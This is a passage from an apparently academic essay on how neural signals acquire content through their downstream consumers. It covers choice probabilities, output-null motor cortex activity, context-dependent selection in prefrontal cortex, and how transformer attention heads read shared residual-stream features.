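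*Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014) reports this ambiguity in simulations of neurons that represent an animal's own movement. Models based on correlated noise and models based on selective weights could both reproduce an unusual pattern in how well these neurons predicted choices.

Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, try to recover how many neurons a readout uses and how long it adds up their spikes, rather than the weight of each neuron. More neurons and a longer period can both improve accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot determine these two quantities. Adding the choice covariances makes it possible to recover both in simulated data, provided that the experimenter records at least as many neurons at once as the readout typically uses. With fewer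 recorded neurons, the experimenter has to make assumptions about the rest of the population.

According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, if the readout is optimal, the formula simplifies so that each neuron's correlation with the animal's estimate equals the animal's discrimination threshold divided by the neuron's own. For example, if an animal can detect a difference of 2 degrees and a decoder using only one neuron needs 10 degrees, that neuron's correlation should be 0.2. If the measured correlations do not follow this pattern, the readout is not optimal.

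The weights from these methods identify a direction in the population's activity, which one would need to know to decide whether two targets use the same signal. But the weights alone do not show that activity along that direction carries information about the stimulus. Intersection information does show this, without assuming a linear readout, but it does not specify the direction.

### Correlation and choice of definition

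Intersection information is a correlational measure, so it can be high for a neuron that merely receives a copy of the signal that drives behaviour and has no influence on the choice. In an experiment that Panzeri and colleagues discuss, mice located a pole with their whiskers, and both the rate and the timing of spikes in touch cortex carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's choice. The experimenters then used light to make the neurons fire when no pole was within reach. The mice responded as if they had felt one, but changing the timing of the light relative to the whisker movements did not change their responses.

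Timing may still matter for other tasks, such as judging texture. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) describes experiments in which rats learned to distinguish electrical pulses delivered only 1 millisecond apart to two sites in touch cortex. This shows that a rat's brain can use timing this precise, but not that it does so when the rat feels a surface.

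Panzeri and colleagues recommend recording neural activity to find which patterns carry sensory information, then imposing those patterns artificially to see which choices they produce. Each pattern should count in proportion to how often it occurs naturally, because an artificial pattern might strongly drive behaviour but rarely occur in normal perception.

The result also depends on how one defines shared information, and the toolbox by Lorenz and colleagues lets users choose between definitions. For the neurons that carry colour and a bias, Bertschinger's definition gives zero bits of intersection information. An older definition by Williams and Beer gives 0.19 bits, because it compares only how much information two sources provide, regardless of whether it is the same information.

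Khosravi, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity*, object that the measure usually treats each neuron in isolation. They instead test whether a neuron's activity improves predictions of behaviour once a model already includes the other recorded neurons. This can expose a neuron that appears to matter only because it is connected to one that does, but it can't correct for unrecorded neurons.

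### Other consumers

An animal's choice is only one of the things its neurons can affect. In the first row of the table of invented cases, the choice follows motion and the colour bit counts as unused. But the colour information might control the monkey's pupils, or be stored in a memory that the monkey needs the next day. An intersection information of zero shows at most that the animal did not use the information for that choice.

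Pica and colleagues point out that one can replace C with the activity of another brain area. I_II(S;R₁;R₂) then measures how much of the stimulus information in area 1 also appears to reach area 2. For the X/Y code, if X and Y vary independently, the measure would be positive for X but not Y at the X target, and the reverse at the Y target. Measuring each target separately addresses readout-relative content more directly than a single number for the whole animal.

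Two areas can also share information because both get it from a third. Feature-specific information transfer, a related measure in the toolbox, reduces this problem by counting only information about a feature that is in the receiving area now and was earlier in the sending area but not in the receiving area. Lorenz and colleagues applied it to electrical recordings from 15 people who were looking for faces in partly hidden images. Activity on each side of the brain predicted later activity on the other, but information about the left eye of the face passed only from the right side to the left, and information about the right eye passed only from left to right. A hidden source that reaches the two sides at different times could still produce a misleading result.

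Even a perfect measure of use would not show what a signal represents for each consumer. In the game with hawks and clouds, both mechanisms respond whenever the signal R occurs, so the intersection information is the same whether C is freezing or pupil widening. The two responses need different conditions to succeed, but the measure does not reflect this because it has no term for whether a response benefited the animal.

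## Does activity that a downstream target ignores still represent something?

Some of the information in an animal's brain has no effect on its behaviour at first. When a monkey sees a target but has to wait for a cue before reaching for it, neurons in its motor cortex start to fire differently depending on where the target is. The arm stays still, even though many of these neurons will later take part in the reach and the motor cortex sends axons to the spinal cord. If these differences in firing don't affect the muscles, then on a consumer-based theory they represent nothing unless they have some other consumer.

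A neuron's tuning while a monkey prepares a reach is only weakly correlated with its tuning during the reach. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, tested this with three monkeys that made reaches of different speeds or curved around virtual barriers. The average correlations in four data sets were 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13, and some neurons reversed their preferences. These results conflict with what was for decades the usual explanation, that preparatory activity is movement activity too weak to cross the threshold for moving. If that were so, a neuron that fires most during rightward reaches should also fire most while the monkey prepares one.

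### Changes that cancel out

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) offered a different explanation in *Cortical activity in the null space*. In their simplest example, two neurons drive one muscle, whose force is the sum of their firing rates, n₁ + n₂. Like the X target, the muscle responds only to the sum, so a change from (15, 5) to (10, 10) or (5, 15) leaves the force at 20. A change is output-null if it cancels out in the target's readout, and output-potent if it alters the readout. Most changes combine the two. For example, raising n₁ by 10 is the same as raising both rates by 5, which adds 10 to the force, and then raising n₁ by another 5 while lowering n₂ by 5, which adds nothing.

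With many neurons and muscles, the equation becomes

M = WN

where N lists the firing rates, M lists the activity of the muscles, and each row of W contains the weights for one muscle. A change ΔN is output-null if WΔN = 0, and all such changes together make up the null space of W. The output-potent changes are the weighted sums of W's rows, which make up its row space. The two spaces are perpendicular, and any change in firing is the sum of one part from each.

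Whether a change is null depends on which targets W includes. Suppose one muscle's force is n₁ + n₂ and another's is n₂ + n₃. A change in n₃ alone is null for the first muscle and potent for the second. The only changes that affect neither muscle are multiples of (1, −1, 1), in which n₁ and n₃ change equally and n₂ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

To test whether preparatory activity cancels out like this, Kaufman and colleagues recorded from primary motor cortex and neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex while monkeys made delayed reaches. They summarised the neural activity with six dimensions and the muscle activity with three, which leaves three output-potent and three output-null dimensions. They fitted W to activity during the movement, then applied it to activity during the delay, when the arm was still.

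Across data sets, preparatory tuning was 2.8 to 8.2 times as strong in the output-null dimensions as in the output-potent ones, with a geometric mean of 4.5. The ratios were lower in single-trial analyses, at 2.1 and 2.7. The cancellation was therefore substantial but incomplete. Similarly, preparatory activity in the premotor cortex lay mostly in dimensions that were null for the primary motor cortex, which would help explain why the primary motor cortex has weaker preparatory activity.

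### Is the null space real?

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, points out that an older method had produced a different result. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues assigned each motor cortex neuron an arrow in its preferred direction, multiplied each arrow by the neuron's firing rate and added them up. This population vector is also a linear readout, and during a delay it already pointed in the direction of the coming reach, so some preparatory activity was output-potent by that measure. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since Georgopoulos's weights predict reach direction and Kaufman's predict muscle activity.

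Lebedev suggests that eye movements explain the difference. Kaufman's monkeys had to look at the centre of the screen during the delay but could look elsewhere once the reach began, while Georgopoulos's monkeys were free to look at the target throughout. Both gaze and attention affect firing in these areas. The activity that Kaufman and colleagues called output-null may therefore reflect gaze and attention and have nothing to do with holding back the arm. Lebedev also allows that eye position may instead have distorted Georgopoulos's results.

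His remaining objection, that the weights in W need not match actual connections, matters more for questions about content. The same problem affects the regressions between brain areas. Some motor cortex neurons correlate with arm muscles even when tests find no fast connection between them. A model fitted to one period may also fail in another. For instance, decoders trained on a monkey walking forwards typically don't work when it walks backwards. If W doesn't describe how motor cortex drives the muscles, activity in W's null space may still reach them, and something else must be keeping the arm still.

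In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied smooth pursuit, in which the eyes follow a moving object. They recorded 146 neurons in a part of the frontal eye fields that helps to control these movements. They fitted a linear readout of eye velocity while two monkeys followed targets in eight directions, then applied it to activity from before the target moved. The readout predicted that the eyes would already be moving at about 2.9 degrees per second, roughly in the direction the target would take. The eyes were actually still, so something other than this readout seems to prevent movement before pursuit begins.

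Darlington and Lisberger propose that the brain uses this activity to set a gain, which determines how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. In the simplest version, eye velocity is the gain multiplied by the motion on the retina, so without motion the eyes stay still, however high the gain. To test this, they moved the target for 50 milliseconds while the monkeys were still waiting. The same brief motion produced a larger eye movement later in the wait, when preparatory activity is stronger. The eye movement was also larger when the monkeys expected fast targets rather than slow ones (3.0 against 2.3 degrees per second). They measured these eye movements in separate sessions from the recordings, so the match between gain and firing is indirect.

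If this is right, whether a change is null for a target depends on what else the target is receiving. A change in the gain has no effect on the eyes while nothing moves, but it has one as soon as something moves. The circuits that control the eyes do not ignore the preparatory activity in the way a muscle ignores the difference between n₁ and n₂.

### A readout that the experimenters chose

When monkeys use a brain-computer interface to move a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex, as in the experiment that Humphries cites, the experimenters choose the readout's weights. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) used such an interface in *Constraints on neural redundancy* to study output-null activity in three monkeys. They summarised the activity of 85 to 94 motor cortex units with ten dimensions, of which two controlled the cursor's velocity and eight had no effect on it. After 200 to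 400 trials, they changed which two dimensions controlled the cursor, and the monkeys had another 400 to 600 trials to learn the new rule.

Hennig and colleagues then tried to predict how activity in the eight null dimensions would be distributed under the new rule. The table gives the average error of each hypothesis, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for a complete mismatch. With the amount of data they had, the lowest achievable error was about 7%.

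| Hypothesis about output-null activity | Error |
|---|---|
| It uses as few spikes as possible | 73.2% |
| It takes any value the neurons can produce, with equal probability | 56.6% |
| It stays as close as possible to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| It varies as it did under the old rule, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
| It is what the monkey used to produce for the same cursor direction | 17.4% |
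| It keeps its old relation to the activity in the two dimensions that now move the cursor | 13.4% |

The last hypothesis was the most accurate in 41 of 42 sessions. Null activity therefore did not vary independently of the activity that moved the cursor. Its distribution differed between cursor directions, so an observer who saw only the null dimensions could partly infer the cursor's direction, even though the decoder did not use those dimensions.

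The decoder is also a reasonable stand-in for a consumer, since the experimenters designed it to move the cursor and the monkeys learned to earn water with it. When the experimenters switched the decoder's rule, two dimensions that had moved the cursor usually stopped doing so, but the variance of activity along them fell only slightly. If those dimensions represented the cursor's velocity for the old decoder, they no longer did for the new one, and the change happened almost entirely in the computer. This is what we should expect if content depends on use.

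A reviewer of the paper asked whether dimensions that were null for the cursor might have been driving muscles, in which case they would not be redundant. The monkeys' arms did not move during the task, and Hennig and colleagues conclude that all ten dimensions were null for the arm. The two that moved the cursor were therefore potent for the cursor and null for the arm at the same time. Hennig and colleagues assume that potent activity would have moved the arm. The pursuit experiment gives some reason to question this, because a gate or a gain further downstream could also have kept the arm still.

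Hennig and colleagues also told the reviewers that their results show only that the activity required by the task limits what the rest of the population can do, not that the brain has no use for output-null activity. Another reviewer suggested that the coupling arises because the neurons influence one another, so the most efficient way to push activity in a potent direction may be to send it through a null direction first.

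### Null now, potent later

We can extend the two-neuron example to show how this might work. Suppose that after the cue, the circuit adds half of the difference n₁ − n₂ to n₁. The states (15, 5), (10, 10) and (5, 15) become (20, 5), (10, 10) and (0, 15), and the forces, which were all 20, become 25, 20 and 15. The difference that had no effect on the muscle while the monkey waited now determines the force.

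If a matrix A turns each population state into the next, a change ΔN affects the muscles by WΔN now, WAΔN one step later, WA²ΔN after two steps, and so on. The change has no effect at any time only if all of these terms are zero. Being null for the muscles at one moment requires only that WΔN be zero, so a null change can still affect them later.

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found evidence of such a transfer. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during delayed reaches in eight directions. Most neurons were active both before and during the reach, but the dimensions their activity occupied in the two periods were closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. How similar two neurons' tuning was during preparation barely predicted how similar it would be a few hundred milliseconds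 later.

Kaufman and colleagues had shown that preparatory activity mostly avoids the few dimensions that drive the muscles. Elsayed and colleagues went further, finding that it avoids nearly all the dimensions that are active during movement, including many that are themselves output-null. They confirmed this in Kaufman's data. Yet the preparatory state, measured before the cue, predicted the state 100 milliseconds into the movement almost perfectly (R² was 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other). In their simple model of this link, activity flows from the preparatory dimensions into the movement dimensions just before the arm moves, and its starting point there sets the size and timing of the activity that follows.

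The prediction is weaker evidence for the model than those figures make it seem. With only eight directions, activity in one period can predict activity in the other without influencing it, if both vary smoothly with direction. Other findings make an influence more likely. According to Churchland and colleagues, preparatory activity also predicts reaction times and variation between movements, and disrupting it delays the reach.

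*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reports that preparatory activity also occurs without an artificial delay, both when monkeys choose for themselves when to reach and before very fast, nearly automatic reaches, when it precedes movement activity by only a few tens of milliseconds. For a given reach direction, the preparatory state was similar in every case. The activity is therefore not just a way of remembering the target during a delay.

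Researchers have since suggested other uses for output-null activity. Darlington and Lisberger cite evidence that the motor cortex first processes visual feedback about an ongoing movement in output-null dimensions, and that the premotor cortex uses such dimensions to adapt to forces that push the arm off course. *Motor Networks*, a commentary on simulations of preparation, treats preparation as a special case of a broader strategy, in which inputs change the motor cortex in ways that don't affect its output yet but could make a later output easier. In both the simulated networks and monkeys, each of two reaches made in quick succession had its own preparatory phase.

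### Three verdicts

If the muscles are the only consumer, it is plausible that output-null activity has no content. In the two-neuron example, (15, 5) and (5, 15) both command a force of 20, and the difference between them never affected whether the muscle's response succeeded. Both states have content for the muscle, but the difference between them adds nothing to it. For the same reason, the eight null dimensions in the cursor experiment have no content for the decoder, even though they carry information about the cursor's direction. Concluding that such activity represents nothing at all would require ruling out every other consumer, and the evidence about preparation suggests that there is at least one.

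That consumer would be the circuit that generates the movement, which includes many of the same neurons a moment later. If the monkey needs a force of 15 but noise puts the two neurons at (15, 5), the muscle's output is correct during the delay, but the preparatory state is already wrong for its later use because the force after the cue will be 25. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* builds its model around this kind of error, with the cortex continually correcting its own activity during preparation based on the movement errors its current state would cause. If real brains do this, whether a preparatory state is right or wrong helps explain what the circuit does before anything reaches the muscles.

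It is harder to say what output-null activity would represent. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, a review of a theory of motor control, says that this activity lets the brain specify a future movement in detail while holding it back. That suggests an instruction, such as "reach right". But the reach succeeds only if the target is on the right, so the same state could also describe where the target is, like the hen's food call in Millikan's example, which both signals food and summons the chicks to eat it.

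Recordings from mice fit this double reading. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 51 brain regions in 15 mice trained to watch moving stripes and lick when they saw a lasting increase in the stripes' speed. In the regions that added up evidence over time, the same patterns of activity reflected both the evidence for a change and the preparation of the lick. These patterns differed from those that accompanied the lick itself, and they collapsed as the lick began.

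This verdict also requires that a circuit can be a consumer of its own earlier activity, which stricter accounts of consumers may not allow. The premotor cortex could avoid this problem, because its preparatory activity is mostly null for the primary motor cortex but might be potent for some other area. That area would be a separate consumer in the ordinary sense.

Churchland and colleagues suggest a third verdict, that preparatory activity has a causal role but may not represent specific factors. They compared several accounts of what the neurons are tuned to, such as the reach's endpoint or its velocity. The best fit was a position in an abstract space that describes how the whole population would behave during the movement, rather than a property of the reach. They infer that preparatory activity is the starting state of a dynamical system, one whose present state determines how it will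 change. A pendulum's starting position likewise determines its swing, but we would not normally say that the position represents the swing.

The evidence counts strongly against the idea that each neuron stands for a fixed feature of the movement, such as its direction. It is less of a problem for consumer-based theories, which can assign content to the state of a population whatever its individual neurons are tuned to. Nothing gave the pendulum the function of starting in a position that matches something else, but learning could have given the preparatory process in motor cortex that function, because monkeys in these experiments earn rewards when the reach matches the target. Someone who prefers the third verdict can accept all this and still say that the dynamics explain the movement without mentioning content. The dispute then resembles the one between Egan and her critics. Even if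 an experiment pushed preparatory activity along a null direction and produced the wrong reach, it would only confirm the causal role that both sides accept.

Even if later use does give the ignored activity content, that does not show that one state can have two contents. In the two-neuron example, the muscle responds to the sum of the rates during the delay, and the circuit later uses their difference. These are different directions, so by the earlier argument they are different vehicles, each with its own content. The two dimensions that moved the cursor are closer to a case of one state with two contents, because they were potent for the cursor and null for the arm. But a target that ignores a signal doesn't give it a second content. Their content would be relative to the target only if the arm had used the same two dimensions for something else.

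## Does content change when context changes which signal is used?

In the cursor experiment, the experimenters changed which dimensions of neural activity affected the cursor. A brain can also change which of its signals it uses on its own. Mante and colleagues trained monkeys to judge moving coloured dots by their motion after one cue and by their colour after another. If use determines what the colour signal represents, the signal might represent colour only after the colour cue.

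### Two signals and one choice

The dots appeared for 0.75 seconds, and the monkey answered after a delay. Many trials were hard, with as few as about 5% of the dots moving together. Over 80 sessions and 163,187 trials, one monkey's choices depended strongly on the cued feature and only weakly on the uncued one. The other monkey also mostly followed the cue over 123,550 trials.

Mante and colleagues then followed the average population state over the course of a trial. While the dots were visible, it moved gradually along the coding direction for choice, one way for one target and the opposite way for the other. Motion and colour pushed it sideways along their own directions, and stronger signals pushed it further. These directions were almost the same after either cue, but the activity after each cue occupied a different region of the space, far apart along a fourth direction, for context.

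The recordings are evidence against the idea that the monkeys ignored a feature because their brains blocked it before it reached the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion after a colour cue pushed the population activity further along the motion direction than medium-strength motion did after a motion cue, even though the strong motion hardly affected the monkeys' choices and the medium-strength motion affected them a great deal. The signal and choice directions also hardly rotated between cues. This is evidence against a second explanation, in which the circuit adds up whatever part of a signal lies along the choice direction, and the cue rotates one of the directions so that only the relevant signal overlaps with choice. These arguments hold for motion in both monkeys but for colour in only one, because the other monkey's colour and choice signals were too similar to rule out early blocking.

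### How a network can ignore a signal it receives

To find a mechanism that fits, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. Every unit received noisy motion and colour inputs and a context input. Training adjusted the connections until a single linear readout gave +1 when the relevant evidence favoured one choice and −1 when it favoured the other. The training did not specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant input, which arrived at full strength.

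The team then switched off the motion and colour inputs and looked for fixed points, states that the network stays in once it reaches them. In each context these states lay roughly on a line along the choice direction, forming a line attractor. If something pushes the network off the line, it returns to the line, but if something moves it along the line, it stays there. Its position along the line can therefore store a running total of the evidence.

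Close to the line, one can approximate the network by linear equations. An invented example with three dimensions shows how they work. Let m and c be the activity along the motion and colour directions, and let x be the position on the attractor, which points along (0, 0, 1). Positive values stand for rightward motion, for red and for evidence in favour of choice 1. In the motion context, the equations are

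dm/dt = −m, dc/dt = −c, dx/dt = m

Motion and colour activity both fade, but while the motion activity lasts, it moves the state along the attractor. x gains whatever m loses, so m + x stays constant. A brief motion input, b_motion = (1, 0, 0), therefore ends up as (0, 0, 1), one step towards choice 1. A brief colour input, b_colour = (0, 1, 0), fades to (0, 0, 0). In the colour context, the last equation becomes dx/dt = c, so c + x stays constant instead and the two outcomes swap.

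The selection vector, s, lists the weights in the sum that stays constant. It is (1, 0, 1) in the motion context and (0, 1, 1) in the colour context. A brief input b produces a total movement of s·b along the attractor.

| Input | b | s·b in the motion context | s·b in the colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward motion | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Red | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Rightward motion and green | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
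| A push along the attractor | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give the general derivation of the selection vector. Near a fixed point, dr/dt = Mr, where r is the displacement from that point and M is a matrix. r is a sum of components that evolve independently, each in proportion to e^(λt) with its own λ. For a line attractor, one λ is zero and the others have negative real parts, so only one component persists. The selection vector measures how much of that component an input contains.

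In the example, neither input has a component along (0, 0, 1), so both are output-null for a readout of x when they arrive. The cue determines which one becomes output-potent. In the trained network, by contrast, both inputs moved the state along the attractor at first. The network's dynamics then reversed the movement caused by the irrelevant input and increased the movement caused by the relevant one.

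### The input or the selection vector?

A feature counts more when it is relevant if s·b is larger in that context, and this can happen because context changes s, b or both. If Δ stands for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average, Pagan and colleagues show that

Δ(s·b) = s̄·Δb + Δs·b̄

They also divide the change in the input, Δb, into a part along the choice direction and a part perpendicular to it. The table gives an invented example of each possibility for the motion input. In every example, s·b is 1 after a motion cue and 0 after a colour cue.

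| What the cue changes | s after a motion cue | s after a colour cue | Motion input after a motion cue | Motion input after a colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selection vector | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| The input, perpendicular to choice | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| The input, along choice | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

In the last row, the irrelevant motion signal still arrives and is even slightly larger than the relevant one. It has no lasting effect because the dynamics cancel its initial push in the wrong direction along the attractor. A strong irrelevant signal in the prefrontal cortex therefore doesn't prove that the selection vector has changed.

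The possibilities also differ in timing. If the cue changes the input along the choice direction, x differs between the contexts as soon as the input arrives. Otherwise, the difference builds up as the activity settles back onto the attractor, so context has little time to change the effect of a signal that arrives just before the animal commits to a choice.

Pagan and colleagues used this difference to study rats. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of short sounds, about 40 a second, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials they had to turn towards the side with more sounds, and in others the correct turn depended on whether more sounds were high or low. The team recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas in seven rats. As in the monkeys, the irrelevant feature still reached these areas, and the choice directions in the two contexts were nearly the same,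 differing by an average of 1.6 degrees.

All the rats did the task well, but they seemed to do it in different ways. In some, the difference between contexts appeared along the choice direction almost immediately after a sound, and in others it grew slowly. The same rat could differ between location and pitch. Where the neural difference grew slowly, context should have less influence on how sounds near the end of a trial affect the rat's turn. Pagan and colleagues found this relation across the seven rats and two features, with a correlation of −0.73 (the theory predicted a negative value). They measured the neural effect from sounds in the first half of the trial and the behavioural effect from sounds in the second half, so the correlation did not come from analysing the same sounds twice.

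These measurements distinguish fast selection from slow selection, but not a change in the selection vector from a change in the input perpendicular to choice. The trained networks don't resolve this ambiguity either. When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 of them, most relied on changes in the selection vector, as in the original study. But the team could also build networks that relied on any mixture of the three mechanisms and whose average activity looked much like the animals'. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) similarly shows that two models fitted the monkey recordings equally well, one in which context changed the dynamics and one in which it subtly changed the inputs.

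### What happens to the signals later in the trial

In the original analysis, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) reanalysed the same recordings in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, allowing each variable more than one direction. They found that both signals lasted as long as the dots, whether or not they were relevant. The signals had seemed to fade because activity rotated out of the direction that first carried them and into others. This rotation was clear for motion in both monkeys, but for colour in only one.

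A decoder could read motion accurately about 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared and colour after about 200. By 300 to 350 milliseconds, it could predict which target the monkey would choose with over 95% accuracy. After that, even the relevant signal probably had little further effect on the choice. Aoi and colleagues suggest that the later directions may serve other computations or other downstream targets. They also note that the selection mechanism fits the early part of the trial but can't by itself explain the rotation.

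### A wrong signal that does no harm

Suppose the cue is for motion, and the dots are mostly red and moving right. The prefrontal cortex should receive (1, 1, 0), but noise in the colour pathway turns this into (1, −1, 0), as if the dots were green. With s = (1, 0, 1), both inputs move the state one step towards choice 1, so the monkey looks at the correct target. After a colour cue, the same error would have made it look at the wrong target. Is the colour signal false on the motion trial?

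If past success fixes the function of the circuit that uses the signal, as on Millikan's theory, it is natural to say that the signal still represents colour after a motion cue, and that it is false. On earlier trials with a colour cue, responding to this activity earned the monkey a reward because the dots were the colour in question, and a motion cue doesn't change that history. Similarly, an atlas with a road in the wrong place is wrong even for someone driving elsewhere. However, consumer-based theories use false signals to explain failures, and nothing failed here, so the falsehood explains only what would have happened after a different cue.

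If current use fixes the function instead, the colour signal has no content on this trial, because the selection vector gives it a weight of zero, and so it is neither true nor false. This matches the monkey's behaviour but has odd results when the cue changes. Suppose a colour cue replaces the motion cue 0.69 units of time after the colour input arrives. The colour activity decays as e^(−t), so half of it remains, and it now moves the state towards the wrong target. On the current-use reading, this activity represented nothing until the cue changed and then became false, though neither the dots nor the activity changed at that moment. It seems simpler to say that the signal was wrong from the start and that the new cue let the error influence the choice.

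The monkeys also didn't ignore the uncued feature completely. But on a theory that explains content by success, the colour signal's small effect on choices in the motion context gives it no content, because success on motion trials doesn't depend on the signal's accuracy. Suppose the selection vector in that context is really (1, 0.1, 1), weak rightward motion gives an input of 0.05, and the dots are green. If the colour signal correctly indicates green, the total is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the monkey chooses wrongly. If noise makes the signal falsely indicate red, the total is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and the monkey chooses correctly.

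"Current use" is also ambiguous, because a function in Cummins's sense depends on which capacity we want to explain. The colour signal contributes nothing to judging motion, but it contributes to the broader capacity to follow either cue, which the monkey has on every trial.

### A function that includes the cue

The historical reading overlooks the monkeys' motion trials. On those trials, following colour lost them rewards whenever colour and motion disagreed. Learning therefore favoured the rule of following colour after a colour cue and motion after a motion cue.

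If the rule were built into the content of the colour signal, no colour signal could be false on a motion trial. Activity for green would represent something like "if colour matters on this trial, the dots are green". After a motion cue, colour doesn't matter, so this statement is true whatever the dots look like. The mistaken signal in the example would therefore count as true even though noise had reversed it, which makes this a poor description of the signal.

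It is better to apply the rule to the sum s·b, since the circuit responds to that sum. In both contexts, moving towards choice 1 succeeds when the target for choice 1 will bring a reward. After either cue, the sum can represent that this target will bring a reward. The cue changes which activity makes up the sum, so it changes the vehicle but not the content. In the example, the sum is 1 and the target does bring a reward, so the sum is true.

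This is consistent with the colour activity representing something by itself. If the cue changes only the selection vector, the pathway that supplies the colour signal works the same way on every trial, and the circuit depends on that pathway being accurate whenever the cue is for colour. On a trial where the colour activity contributes nothing to the sum, it can therefore misrepresent colour while the sum is true. The historical reading and the one that includes the cue are compatible if we treat the colour activity and the sum as separate vehicles. Together they explain both kinds of trial without requiring the colour signal's content to switch on and off.

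The answer depends on the mechanism. If the cue blocks colour before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, that area contains no unattended colour signal that could be false, although the visual cortex may still contain one. Two rats could therefore make the same choices but differ in whether their frontal areas contain a false signal. If the cue instead changes the direction along which a feature arrives, the same pattern of activity might stand for different things in different tasks. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this in monkeys that did three tasks. Part of the activity in and around the frontal eye field reflected a location in the same way in every task, while in another part the readout of location varied with the task.

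Wrong signals do occur in recordings from error trials. Aoi and colleagues looked at mistakes one monkey made when motion and colour were weakest. On average, the decoded value of the stimulus had the wrong sign, while the decoded context was nearly always right. The monkey seems to have followed the correct feature but misperceived it. However, the activity patterns for motion and colour were correlated with the pattern for choice, so some of the reversal may reflect the choice itself. These were also errors about the relevant feature. An unattended signal with the wrong sign would not affect behaviour, so an experimenter could find it only by decoding.

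### The same position after different cues

The position on the choice axis is a better candidate for content that changes with context. Monkeys and rats use nearly the same choice direction in both contexts, so the vehicle stays the same. But a position of x = 1 on this axis results from rightward motion after a motion cue and from redness after a colour cue. Hacohen and Vishne use this experiment to argue that one state can represent both motion and colour, but they rely on the separate motion and colour directions rather than this shared one.

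On Neander's theory, which looks at what a system has the function of responding to, x might represent motion after one cue and colour after the other. On a consumer-based theory, its content stays the same. The circuits that move the eyes use x to select a target, and their response succeeds when that target brings a reward, whichever feature made it the right one. The position therefore represents in both contexts that this is the target to look at. Unlike the shared condition in the cloud case, this condition is exactly what the response needs in order to succeed each time.

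The content of x would change only for a target that needed information about the dots themselves, such as a memory circuit that stored their colour after colour trials and their direction after motion trials. That circuit would also need to receive the context signal, because x alone doesn't indicate which feature produced it. Its input would then be the combination of x and context, which is a different vehicle from the one that guides the eyes.

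## How do attention heads and layers read a shared feature in a transformer?

Researchers have access to every weight in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, but not to every weight in a brain. They can use a transformer's weights to calculate what each part of the network reads from a shared signal, then change the signal to check.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early model that many of these studies use, the list has 768 numbers. The list starts as a code for the token, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Each artificial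 neuron in the feed-forward layer takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a vector to the stream. After the last layer, the output map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

All these parts add to the same vector, so *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) expresses the input to any layer as an exact sum of earlier parts' outputs.

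### What each reader computes

Suppose a feature is a direction d in the stream. When the feature is active with strength a, it adds a·d to the stream. Each reader multiplies the stream by its own fixed weights, so from this feature it receives a times its amount in the table.

| Reader | What it computes from d | What the result affects |
|---|---|---|
| Head, query | W_Q d | Which earlier positions this position draws on |
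| Head, key | W_K d | How strongly later positions draw on this one |
| Head, value | W_V d | What the head copies from this position |
| Feed-forward neuron | w·d | How active the neuron becomes |
| Output map | W_U d | The score of each possible next token |

In GPT-2 small, each of a head's three projections reduces the residual stream's 768 numbers to 64, so changes along at least 704 independent directions don't affect that projection's output.

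A head compares the query from the current position, t, with the key from an earlier position, s. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) writes the resulting score as

score = (W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ B x_s

where x_t and x_s are the streams at the two positions and B = W_QᵀW_K. The head rescales the scores and converts them into shares of attention that add up to 1. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either stream as long as the other stays fixed. The earlier position in effect supplies the weights, Bx_s, with which the head reads the current one. This differs from the linear readouts in earlier sections, whose weights did not depend on the activity of other cells.

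B can also treat the two positions differently. Let N be a feature for names and G a feature for verbs of giving. One head might have GᵀBN = 4 and NᵀBG = 0. At the word "gave", it attends to earlier names, so N acts as a key. Another head might have these values swapped, so that at a name it attends to earlier verbs of giving, and N acts as a query. In the first head, G and N add 4 to the score if both have strength 1, and 16 if both have strength 2. If N is absent from the earlier position, this interaction adds nothing, however strong G is.

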